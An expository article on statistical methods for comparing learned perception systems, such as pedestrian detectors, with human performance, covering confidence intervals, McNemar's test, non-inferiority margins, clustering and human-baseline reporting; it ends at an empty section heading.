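# Testing learned perception systems against human performance: statistical methods and what they show about safety

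## What a perception component does and why it is compared with people

A learned perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a judgement about what is there. Engineers train it on examples, whereas older software followed hand-written rules. Such components mark pedestrians in camera images, tumours in scans and matching faces in photographs. A wrong judgement can injure someone, so developers and regulators need to know how often the component errs. To interpret that error rate, they often compare it with the error rate of people doing the same task.

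The result of comparing a perception component with people depends on which people took part, which cases they judged and what counted as an error. Even if the component clearly outperforms people, the comparison may not show that the machine using it is safe.

A camera-based pedestrian detector in a car is an ordinary example of all of this. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has adopted a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives September 2029 as the deadline for most manufacturers.

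### From image to brake

Carmakers rarely publish details of how their detectors work. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released nearly everything about theirs, including the images and test results. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should use it in a real car.

In one emergency braking system for pedestrians, a radar detects an object ahead and the software computes the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a neural network. The network divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts rectangular boxes that might contain a pedestrian, with a confidence score for each box. The software removes duplicates and keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, here 0.448. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks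 whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check for implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The detector outputs only a box and its score. The radar, the brakes, the tyres and (in an assisted car) the driver belong to the system around it. Borg and colleagues also count the anomaly check and the rules as part of the component, but they exclude braking. Production cars have a similar division. In *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, Mihalascu describes recognising an obstacle as one step, after which the system must still account for distance and road conditions and predict collisions.

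SMIRK's tests show why it matters to distinguish detecting a pedestrian from avoiding a collision. Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. The detector had a perfect score, and the car began to brake at the first possible frame every time, but it still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which left about a second to brake, and the car barely slowed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the collision.

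Errors in the perception component can also cause a crash. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that searches simulated scenes for failures. In one scene, a broken-down car and some traffic cones blocked the road. The neural network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the vehicle began its lane change too late and crashed. Dreossi and colleagues test the whole vehicle because they consider a formal specification of the perception component "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write.

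### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

For most safety-critical software, an engineer can specify what the program must do and then check the program against that specification. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, relies on this practice. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that the standard assumes a complete specification of each component's safety requirements. A complete specification gives exactly one correct output for every allowed input. For a pedestrian detector, it would have to state whether each pixel array a camera could produce shows a pedestrian.

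Salay and Czarnecki try to define a pedestrian by rules. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But this rule misses people who are in a wheelchair, have one arm, or have their head hidden behind another object. A second rule says that anything eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, which excludes lamp posts but not dustbins. The hard cases are those that neither rule settles. The first rule is also difficult to apply, because a computer can't find legs in pixels without a definition of a leg, and nobody has one.

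Dictionaries don't define "pedestrian" well enough for a perception component. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", excludes wheelchair users, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes. Using "person" instead would include the driver of an oncoming car.

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that about half of the methods, by weight, don't apply without a specification, even if engineers can interpret how the trained model works.

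One response is to treat the training examples as the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* treats the data set as part of the specification and calls for it to meet the same standards of correctness and completeness. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) likewise calls the training data an implicit specification, but concedes that it lacks mathematical precision. Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute, and their objection seems right. Unlike a specification, a training set doesn't cover cases nobody has collected. It probably contains few dangerous cases, because those are rare, and nothing guarantees that it represents conditions on the road. Engineers can write partial specifications, for example that moving a pedestrian a few pixels to the right must not change the answer. These are worth having because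 they catch some errors, but they don't define which images contain a pedestrian.

People can tell whether nearly any image contains a pedestrian, even though they can't say how they do it. Salay and Czarnecki remark in passing that every human is an expert on recognising pedestrians. People are therefore an obvious substitute for the missing specification. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a requirement that if a change to an image doesn't affect human decisions, it shouldn't affect the component's either. The limits on such changes come from experiments with human participants. People also do the job now, so comparing a component's error rate with theirs shows what would be gained or lost by replacing them.

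Regulators also use human performance as a standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover assisted systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so they don't apply to an emergency brake that backs up a human driver. They also concern driving as a whole, of which perception is one part. The draft contained no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

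### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring a perception component requires ground truth, the answers that scorers treat as correct. In SMIRK, the simulator placed the pedestrian, so the ground truth is exact to the pixel. With photographs of real streets, people usually draw the boxes, so the ground truth includes their mistakes.

The test set is the collection of cases, kept out of training, on which engineers measure performance. SMIRK's final test set has 208,884 images, mostly of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appear in the training images. A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, equipment and populations for which its designers intend it. SMIRK's are very easy: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

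A detector can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a pedestrian without a box, and a false alarm is a box without a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rated both as potentially fatal, but for a miss the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract a car that brakes hard for nothing. (Take the driver away and the first of those comforts goes too.)

The table gives the counts from SMIRK's final test for images with the pedestrian or object within 50 m of the car.

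| | Detector alone | Detector plus anomaly check |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians present | 87,012 | 87,012 |
| Hits | 86,847 | 84,085 |
| Misses | 165 | 2,927 |
| False alarms | 178 | 21 |
| Sensitivity | 99.8% | 96.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of present targets that the component detects, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The anomaly check removed most of the false alarms but multiplied the misses by almost eighteen. Whether that is a good trade depends on how a miss and a false alarm each affect the car, which the table doesn't show.

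Specificity is the share of target-free cases that the component correctly passes. The table omits it because a detector may put a box anywhere in an image, so there is no sensible way to count the places where it rightly put none. Borg and colleagues use false alarms per image instead. Specificity can be calculated for a simpler question, such as whether the image contains a pedestrian at all. If a component correctly passes 980 of 1,000 images without pedestrians, its specificity is 98%. On an empty road at ten frames a second, that would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average. SMIRK avoids most of these false alarms by running its detector only after the radar has detected an object.

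Scoring rules can affect the results as much as the detector does. SMIRK's box counts as a hit only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Of 512 false alarms on images of the child, 507 came when the child was more than 80 m away and filled so few pixels that a good fit was difficult. Braking would still be right even if the box fit the child badly. The choice of denominator can also mislead. One of SMIRK's requirements is a 93% rate within 80 m, calculated by dividing hits by all images, including those with nobody in them. A flawless detector would score 96.3% by this method, and SMIRK's scored 96.1%.

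All these figures also depend on the mix of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which engineers trained or tested a component and the cases in which it is used. The shift can be obvious, such as a change from day to night, or subtler, such as a change in how many pedestrians are partly hidden. SMIRK's test set contains 1,031 images of partly hidden pedestrians, and the detector alone missed 165 of them, a sensitivity of 84%. The total number of misses within 50 m was also 165, so these are probably the same images. If so, the detector missed no nearby pedestrian who was in full view, and the 99.8% is high largely because hidden pedestrians are rare in the test set, about one in 84. If one nearby pedestrian in five were partly hidden, the same detector would miss about 3.2% of nearby pedestrians instead of 0.2%.

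### Which people

A study that compares this detector with people has to choose which people to use. It could test average members of the public at a screen, trained experts such as professional image labellers (or radiologists, in medical imaging), or a panel of experts whose judgments are combined. It can also compare the detector with an attentive driver at the wheel, or with drivers as they actually are, including those who are tired or looking at a phone.

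The choice of human comparison group can decide the result. In an invented example, a detector misses 2 of every 100 pedestrians in a set of dusk scenes. Members of the public miss 4, the real mix of drivers 5, attentive drivers 1.5, trained labellers 1 and a panel of labellers 0.5, all with the same rate of false alarms. The detector does better than the public and the real mix of drivers but worse than the other three groups, so a report could accurately call it either better or worse than humans. If the panel's verdict is also used as the ground truth, nothing can score better than the panel, because every disagreement with it counts as an error.

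A reasonable argument for using actual drivers as the reference is that they cause the crashes a better system would prevent, but this makes their inattention part of the standard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the robotaxi company, rejects the ordinary licence test as too low a standard and chooses a "nominal safe driver" instead, while acknowledging that the wide range of human ability makes this benchmark hard to define. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tries to define the legal phrase "careful and competent". It interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations, where a less skilled driver would be an unsatisfying reference. A reference driver can also be too careful, and a car built to match one would make very little progress on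 the road.

The UN rules leave much of this open. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement using quite different definitions of the driver.

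For an automatic emergency brake, the right human reference depends on the type of error. The brake matters most when the driver has already failed to react, so even a detector with a mediocre miss rate may help. False alarms should be compared with the behavior of an attentive driver, who would have kept driving because the road was empty.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who reports that a pedestrian detector outperforms people may mean that it is more accurate than people on the test set, that it is more accurate than people in use, or that the car containing it is safe.

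Counts like those in the table can support the claim about the test set if there are enough images and people have been scored on the same ones. The claim about use also requires that the test images resemble what the component would see on the road, and that the people in the study perform roughly as they would when driving. Someone studying still images at a desk may not perform that way.

People and machines can perform very differently on a particular kind of case, such as pedestrians in reflective clothing. At night, drivers can see a person in dark clothing from 25 m and a person in reflective clothing from 140 m, according to ADAC Foundation figures in Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*. Yet when ADAC, the German automobile club, tested the emergency braking of six current car models, reflective clothing caused problems, as Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*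 reported in October 2026. Most of the cars failed to brake in time for a child in a reflective jacket who ran out from behind a parked car, according to Auto Świat's *Założył odblaski i "zniknął" dla aut. Nawet nie próbowały hamować*. The test covered whole cars, so the fault may lie in the detector or in a later part of the system, and 140 m of visibility would be little help to a human driver either if a child ran out at the last moment. Still, if a test set contains few reflective jackets, a detector could have an excellent average score that doesn't reveal the problem.

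The claim about safety also depends on the rest of the car. SMIRK hit two pedestrians whom it had detected without delay, while a detector that performs worse than people may still be part of a safe system. Salay and Czarnecki suggest running the learned detector alongside a conventionally programmed component that only separates objects from empty space, a task engineers may be able to specify completely. A car that avoids every object doesn't need to recognise pedestrians to avoid them.

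The accuracy a car needs can be derived without a human score. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, start from the crash risk in each driving situation and work back to the range at which the detector must find a pedestrian and how uncertain it may be. A detector that matches people might fall short of these requirements or exceed them. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to connect the comparison with people to the requirements. A reader study, a track trial and a crash record each bear on different parts of that argument, so the three claims have to be checked against the evidence one at a time.

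## Statistical methods for comparing a component with people

An invented example shows how many images are enough to test a claim about accuracy on a test set, and why the component and the people should judge the same ones. A pedestrian detector and a human reference each judge whether the same 2,000 street images contain a pedestrian. The detector is wrong about 60 images (3.0%) and the human about 80 (4.0%). The table shows how their errors overlap.

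| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component right | 1,900 | 40 | 1,940 |
| Component wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

The component's one-percentage-point lead over the human can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on where the images and the human came from.

### The interval around an error rate

The 3.0% figure would change if someone collected another 2,000 images on the same roads. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method that produces the range should capture the true error rate in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage of samples in which it actually does so is its coverage. If coverage is only 85%, anyone who takes the ranges at face value will be overconfident.

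Textbooks start with the Wald interval, which is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for an observed error rate p on n images. For the component, this gives 2.3% to 3.7%. The formula assumes symmetrical sampling error, which is badly wrong when p is close to 1 or, as with any decent detector, close to 0. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), the Wald interval had a mean coverage of 85.1% on samples of 20, and coverage fell almost to zero at the extremes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases. With high accuracy and fewer than 50 cases, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

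The Wilson interval fixes most of the Wald interval's problems. It contains every candidate error rate that a standard test wouldn't reject given the data, where the test calculates sampling error at the candidate rate instead of the observed one. A shortcut called the Agresti-Coull interval gives a similar result by adding two errors and two correct answers to the data and then applying the Wald formula.

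The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, and its coverage never drops below 95%, but this guarantee makes the interval wider. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that no interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, because errors come in whole numbers. A method that guarantees at least 95% must therefore exceed 95% at some rates. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals as compromises between the liberal Wald interval and the conservative Clopper-Pearson interval.

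The bootstrap uses resampling instead of the formula. A computer draws 2,000 images at random from the original 2,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the error rate in the new set and repeats this thousands of times. In the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for measures whose intervals have no convenient formula, such as F1, which combines the share of targets found with the share of detections that are correct.

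For 60 errors in 2,000 images, all four methods give an interval of roughly 2.3% to 3.8%. The choice of method matters for smaller groups, for example if 50 of the images show wheelchair users and the component errs on one of them.

| Method | 95% interval for 1 error in 50 |
|---|---|
| Wald | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 6% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 10.6% |

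The Wald interval includes negative error rates. Both it and the bootstrap also suggest that a 10% error rate for wheelchair users is out of the question, when the data can't exclude it. (With no errors in the 50 images, both would shrink to a single point at zero.)

Studies of the bootstrap disagree somewhat. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) used the results of 19 models on each of 24 tasks, 12 in classification and 12 in segmentation (outlining organs or tumours). They fitted a distribution to each set of results, drew 10,000 synthetic test sets from it at each of several sizes, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. The percentile bootstrap was the most robust method overall. For accuracy, the Wilson interval had a meaningful advantage only below about 25 cases. At 10 cases, its median coverage was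 close to 95%, against 91% for the percentile bootstrap.

Anglin, however, found that the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage when the true proportion was 0.95, and recommended adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. A perception component with an error rate of a few percent is closer to Anglin's case than to the typical model in a survey of medical tasks, so a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval is the safer choice for a plain error rate. Software defaults are not a reliable guide to choosing a method either. SciPy, a widely used Python library, defaults to a more elaborate bootstrap called BCa, but André and colleagues found that BCa's coverage for medians gets worse as the sample grows.

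### Comparing the answers image by image

The obvious way to compare 3.0% with 4.0% is to treat them as results from two separate groups of 2,000 images. The gap is then about 1.7 times its standard error, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points, where positive numbers favour the component.

But the component and the human were tested on the same images, and both got 40 of them wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect only two or three shared errors. When a sample happens to contain more hard images, both error rates rise and the gap between them changes little. The gap therefore varies less from sample to sample than the unpaired calculation implies.

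McNemar's test uses only the 60 images on which exactly one of the two, the component or the human, erred. It excludes the other 1,940, on which both were right or both were wrong. If the component and the human were equally good, the 60 would split about 30 to 30, but they split 40 to 20. The test statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20), or about 6.7, which exceeds the chi-squared threshold of 3.84 at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.01. The difference in error rates is 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of √((0.03 − 0.01²)/2,000), where 0.03 is the share of images on which exactly one erred. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

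McNemar's test has several versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference, where a good test should give a false positive about 5% of the time. The exact version averaged only 2%, so it needs more data than necessary to detect a real difference. The chi-squared version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p version, a compromise, never exceeded 5%. With 60 disagreements the choice hardly matters, because the exact test gives p = 0.013 and the other two give about 0.010.

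A small p-value doesn't mean a large difference. The same 60 disagreements in a test of two million images would give the same chi-squared, but the error rates would differ by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The totals also combine misses with false alarms. The 20 errors that only the component made could all be missed pedestrians, and the 40 that only the human made could all be false alarms. The component would then have significantly worse sensitivity than the human, despite making fewer errors overall. Researchers should therefore run the test once on the images with pedestrians and once on those without.

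### Better than people, or not much worse

A developer can claim superiority only if the whole interval for the difference lies above zero, as the interval of 0.2 to 1.8 does. Many developers would accept a weaker result, because a component that is cheaper or never gets tired may be worth having even if it is no more accurate than people. A component exactly as good as people would meet a standard like the UN's for automated driving, but could show superiority only by chance. *Determining the sample size required* makes the same point about comparing surgical implants with a benchmark failure rate, and recommends a non-inferiority design instead.

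A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance that the developer or regulator will accept in return for the component's other benefits. EMA, the European medicines regulator, recommends fixing the margin in the study protocol. After the study, the two-sided 95% interval must lie entirely on the acceptable side of the margin. In the running example, with a margin of 0.5 points, the interval's lower limit must be above −0.5.

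Failing to find a difference is not evidence of non-inferiority, because a small enough test can miss even a large difference. This mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant result from a superiority test.

Nobody has a formula for choosing the non-inferiority margin. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles on such trials, found that 98% specified a margin but only 45% justified it. In *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a British team evaluating breast-screening software chose a margin of 5 percentage points instead of the traditional 10, and conceded that 5 might still be too large. A 5-point margin would certainly be too large for the pedestrian detector, because people err on 4% of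 the images and the margin could let through a component that errs more than twice as often.

Drug regulators have a more principled approach to choosing a non-inferiority margin, which *Through the looking glass* explains using the notation of an American draft guidance from 2010. M1 is the whole effect of the existing treatment compared with a placebo, and M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors could accept losing. The final version, FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), covers drugs and biological products. This approach doesn't transfer well to perception. The placebo for a pedestrian detector would be a detector that never finds anyone, so if people find 96% of pedestrians, M1 is 96 percentage points, a margin that would rule out almost no detector. M2 has to come from an estimate of how many extra misses the rest of the car can compensate for.

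When the margin is chosen and which confidence level is used matter as much as the margin's size. Anyone who has already seen the results can pick a margin just beyond the interval. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, which compared software with endoscopists, combined a 10-point margin with a 90% interval, a more lenient standard than EMA's. A recent study of AI-read electrocardiograms, *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, is closer to good practice. It used Clopper-Pearson intervals, applied McNemar's test to the disagreements, and checked a 5-point margin, stated in advance, against a 95% interval.

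### Twenty frames from the same drive

The analysis so far has assumed 2,000 unrelated images. Suppose instead that the images are 20 frames from each of 100 drives. Frames from one drive share the weather, the road, the camera and often the pedestrian, so if the component beats the human on one frame, it will probably do so on the next.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in the paired difference that lies between drives. The paired difference is +1 when only the human errs, −1 when only the component errs, and 0 otherwise. The design effect, which Anglin takes from survey statistics, is 1 + ρ(B − 1), where ρ is the correlation and B is the number of frames per drive. If the correlation is 0.2 and each drive has 20 frames, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, so the 2,000 frames carry as much information as about 417 unrelated images.

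The standard error grows by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2, so the interval for the difference now runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 points. This no longer shows superiority, or even non-inferiority with the 0.5-point margin. A 90% interval would have a lower limit of about −0.4 and would show non-inferiority, which is a good reason to settle the confidence level before anyone sees the data.

Collecting more frames from the same 100 drives barely helps. Even with an unlimited number of frames, the lower limit would still be just below −0.5 if the correlation stayed the same. Collecting 2,000 frames from 2,000 drives would restore the original interval. The next table gives the number of images needed for an 80% chance of success, assuming the component and the human still disagree on 3% of images.

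| Claim | True advantage of component | Unrelated images | Images at 20 per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | 1 point | 2,350 | 11,300 |
| Non-inferiority, 0.5-point margin | 1 point | 1,040 | 5,000 |
| Non-inferiority, 0.5-point margin | None | 9,400 | 45,200 |

Showing that two equally good observers are within half a point of each other takes about four times as many images as showing that one is a full point better.

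The bootstrap can handle clustering if it resamples whole drives. A cluster bootstrap keeps every frame from each drive it draws, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the frames within the drive. Anglin tested both on simulated texts by 20 people, about 30 texts each, adding the artificial observations described earlier. Coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. An Agresti-Coull interval based on the effective sample size, with a further correction for the small number of people, also reached 94.7%.

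Some recent studies do adjust for clustering. *FOCUS* (2026), on software that reads brain-tissue slides during surgery, resampled by slide to calculate intervals for the agreement between pathologists. André and colleagues did not cover clustered images in their large study, but they warn that ignoring clusters generally makes intervals too narrow. Clusters also matter when the data are split into training and test sets. If frames from one drive end up in both, the component can exploit quirks of that drive, and its score will be too high.

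### People are a sample too

The human error count of 80 also depends on who labelled the images. Suppose that 4.0% is the average of five labellers with error rates of 2.5%, 3.2%, 4.0%, 4.6% and 5.7%. The component has a lower error rate than all but the best of them. If we account only for variation between labellers and treat the 2,000 images as the only ones of interest, the interval for the component's average advantage runs from −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

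An analysis treats readers as "fixed" when its conclusion concerns only the people in the study, and as "random" when they stand for a larger population, such as all radiologists. Cases can be fixed or random in the same way. Most claims about "human performance" require treating both readers and cases as random.

Medical researchers have methods for this, because they have long compared scanners by having several radiologists read the same patients' images. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The Obuchowski-Rockette method models the score of reader j with scanner i as

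μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, τᵢ the effect of the scanner and Rⱼ the reader's general skill. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ allows one reader to gain more from a scanner than another does, and εᵢⱼ is the error due to the particular cases. These errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. The jackknife, which recalculates the scores with one case left out at a time, can estimate the correlations. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the older Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method as a special case of this framework. The framework is still used, for example in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, which treated both readers and cases as random.

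Generalising to other people requires a lot of data. Hillis and Schartz use data from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculate how many cases a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. With five readers, it would need 126 cases if the readers are treated as fixed and 213 if both readers and cases are treated as random. With three random readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, some differences in image quality were no longer significant when the analysis treated the five observers as random.

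A perception component doesn't quite fit the model because it is another reader, not a scanner that every reader uses. *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, on computer-aided detection in mammograms, solves this by subtracting the software's score from each radiologist's score on the same cases and testing whether the average difference is zero. The test allows for variation among both radiologists and cases, whereas an earlier method allowed only for variation among radiologists. On data from nine radiologists who outperformed the software, allowing for variation among cases as well raised the p-value from 0.00015 to 0.04. At a stricter false-alarm rate, the p-value rose from 0.22 to 0.67.

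A single expert's score contains no information about how much experts differ. If the 80 errors belong to one labeller, McNemar's test supports the claim that the component errs less often than that labeller on images like these. The component would have been half a point worse than the best of the five labellers and 2.7 points better than the worst. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis when there are fewer. The readers also have to come from the right population. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* found that software reading mammograms was non-inferior to the least experienced radiologists but less accurate than radiologists overall.

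Averaging people's scores can also mislead, because it can understate their skill. Two equally skilled radiologists might differ in how readily they raise alarms, so that one has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity and the other has 80% and 95%. Averaging each measure gives 87.5% for both. But if either radiologist aimed for a balance between misses and false alarms, they might well reach 90% for both, because the curve that links sensitivity to specificity bulges outwards. Software with 89% for both would then beat the average despite being less skilled than either radiologist. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) reports that this is the most common way of averaging in the AI literature and that it consistently favours the software. It recommends fitting a curve to the radiologists' results instead. A similar reanalysis of CheXNet, a well-known network for chest X-rays, left its reported advantage over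 radiologists unconvincing.

### Testing many subgroups

A component that outperforms people overall can still do worse than them at night or when detecting children, so developers should also compare the two in subgroups. If they run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no true differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, so the running example's p-value of 0.01 would no longer be significant.

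The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with 0.05 × k/20. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. This limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%. *FOCUS* applied this procedure to its comparisons between software and pathologists.

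These corrections reduce the risk of reporting differences that don't exist, but they make it easier to miss a subgroup in which the component really is inferior, which is the worse mistake for a safety claim. Small subgroups increase that risk. If 100 of the 2,000 images were taken at night, there would be about three disagreements among them. Even if the component were wrong in all three, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.25. The test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, and six are enough only if they all go in the same direction. A table of subgroups with no significant differences may therefore contain no evidence of safety. Requiring non-inferiority in every subgroup avoids this problem, because a subgroup with too few images then fails, but it also requires a very large test set.

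### Two audits of published comparisons

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. The papers compare models with other models, not with people, but the same statistical methods apply. More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed existing ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median lead was one percentage point of accuracy, as in the running example, and the median classification test set had 500 images.

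They then estimated the probability that each paper's winner was really no better than its runner-up, given the reported results. They could do this for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. A probability of 50% would mean that the ranking was no better than chance.

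The 86% is probably too high. The estimate depends on how often both methods are right on the same image, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median from a separate set of tasks, and where a paper's accuracies made that impossible, they used the nearest possible value. For two methods that are each 90% accurate, that value is 80%, which would mean they never fail on the same image, but real methods share many failures. In the running example, this rule would put the probability of a false claim at about 4.5%, while the actual overlap gives about 0.5%. The finding that significance tests are scarce doesn't depend on these assumptions.

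In their simulations, a test set had to be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support a gain of 0.01 in accuracy. In the running example, 2,000 unrelated images were enough only because the component and the human disagreed so rarely. A comparison with more disagreements, or with clustered images, would need more images.

The study by André and colleagues gives sample sizes for measuring a single model. For accuracy, about 50 cases bring the coverage of a percentile bootstrap interval to roughly 94%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count equally, needs about three times as many. Intervals with good coverage can still be wide. An interval 0.1 wide takes about 250 cases in classification, and one 0.05 wide takes about 1,000 for balanced accuracy. An interval 0.05 wide extends 2.5 points either way, which is too wide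 to resolve a one-point lead. Coverage was worst on test sets dominated by one class, as test sets for rare hazards almost always are. With 50 cases, every serious failure of the percentile bootstrap for accuracy came from an imbalanced set.

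## How human scores are measured

In the running example, the human labeller made 80 errors on 2,000 images. The same labeller would probably have made a different number with a tenth of a second per image, a larger screen or better pay. Testing more labellers shows how much people differ, but if they all follow the same protocol, the interval around their average doesn't measure how much that average would change under a different one.

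### What published baselines leave out

Most of the evidence on how human scores are measured comes from benchmarks for general-purpose models, but tests of pedestrian detectors face the same measurement problems. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a person or model answers a question about an image. Fifty-two of the papers reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Of the 47 numerical human scores, 40 were above 70%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody could repeat them from the papers alone.

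Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They assessed the baselines with a checklist based on their own recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting one. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

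*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, illustrates what adequate documentation of a human baseline would contain. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the people's test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

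The way human scores are measured can change a result. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests, to their sources. The best systems beat people on six of the tests, but on almost all ten, people had answered only a sample of the systems' questions. The sample was 300 of 1,400 questions on one test and about 3% on another. Where pay was reported, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead on the test with the lowest rate. This is a guess, because the better-paid workers did different tasks and had more training.

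Some of the SuperGLUE scores are averages over individuals, while others come from a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. The same five people could therefore produce a "human score" of 80% or 94%. (Real people tend to stumble over the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller.)

Other benchmarks take their human scores from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, does this and documents where its versions differ from the originals. Its visual recognition images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably score higher on the new test than they did on the original. That makes the comparison too favourable to the agents, which also had the advantage of working without response deadlines.

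### The same images under four viewing conditions

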